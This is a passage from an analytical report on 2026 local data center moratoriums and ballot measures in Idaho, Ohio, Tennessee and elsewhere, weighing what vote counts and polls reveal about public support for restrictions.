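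The lack of applications creates a legal difficulty in Idaho too. Boise's warnings about electricity and water explain why a mega data center could be harmful, but "imminent" suggests that the harm is close, and an opponent could argue that it wasn't. The city could answer that a developer might file at any time and that the Rhea Data application had shown the risk was real. That answer is reasonable, but it would be stronger if there were a proposal inside the city.

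Other Idaho governments had already adopted emergency moratoriums on data centers. Bannock County adopted one in July to give staff time to study the effects and write rules (Jackson, 2026, *Bannock County approves 180-day emergency moratorium on data center permits*). The city of Mountain Home followed in late October (Pace, 2026, *Mountain Home City Council passes emergency moratorium on data center projects*). Both acted before the midterms, so Boise's vote continued an existing trend, although the election results may have encouraged McLean to act when she did.

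### The 2026 ballot measures

Voters decided 47 local measures on data centers in 2026 through November 4, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The result favored tighter control in 46 of them. The total was still 47 on November 13, with four more votes due in December (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

Voters decided 41 of the measures on November 3 and favored control of data centers in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that day that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13 cases, voters appear to have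 rejected proposals that would have helped the industry.

Voters in Oregon, Ohio, passed one of the partial bans, which covers data centers that use more than 25 MW (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). News of that result on November 4 could have added to the confusion with Oregon City.

The count is good evidence that restrictions usually win when a community votes on them. They won in several states and in many forms, from advisory questions to bans. A council facing a similar dispute has reason to expect that voters would support a pause.

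It is much weaker evidence about places that held no vote, because a measure usually needs a dispute and people willing to organize. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents gathered 425 signatures to force each of two December votes on bonds for a data center project. A town where nobody objects, or where no developer has shown interest, is less likely to hold a vote. More than two thirds of the 41 November measures were also in just two states, with 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois.

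The count also doesn't show how many people support restrictions, because a measure that passes with 51% of the vote counts the same as one that passes with 90%. All 21 of Ohio's November measures favored control, but in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers. If support were 71% in every town, every town would approve a ban even though 29% of its residents did not support one.

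Elected officials have also been more divided than the ballot results might suggest. Greenwood reports that in October the Memphis city council rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 tie and then passed a 135-day one by 7–5.

DHM Research's July poll of Oregon voters is better evidence of opinion in Oregon City than votes in Ohio or Illinois are, because it included people in places with no local dispute. But its statewide sample is too small to show what Oregon City residents think.
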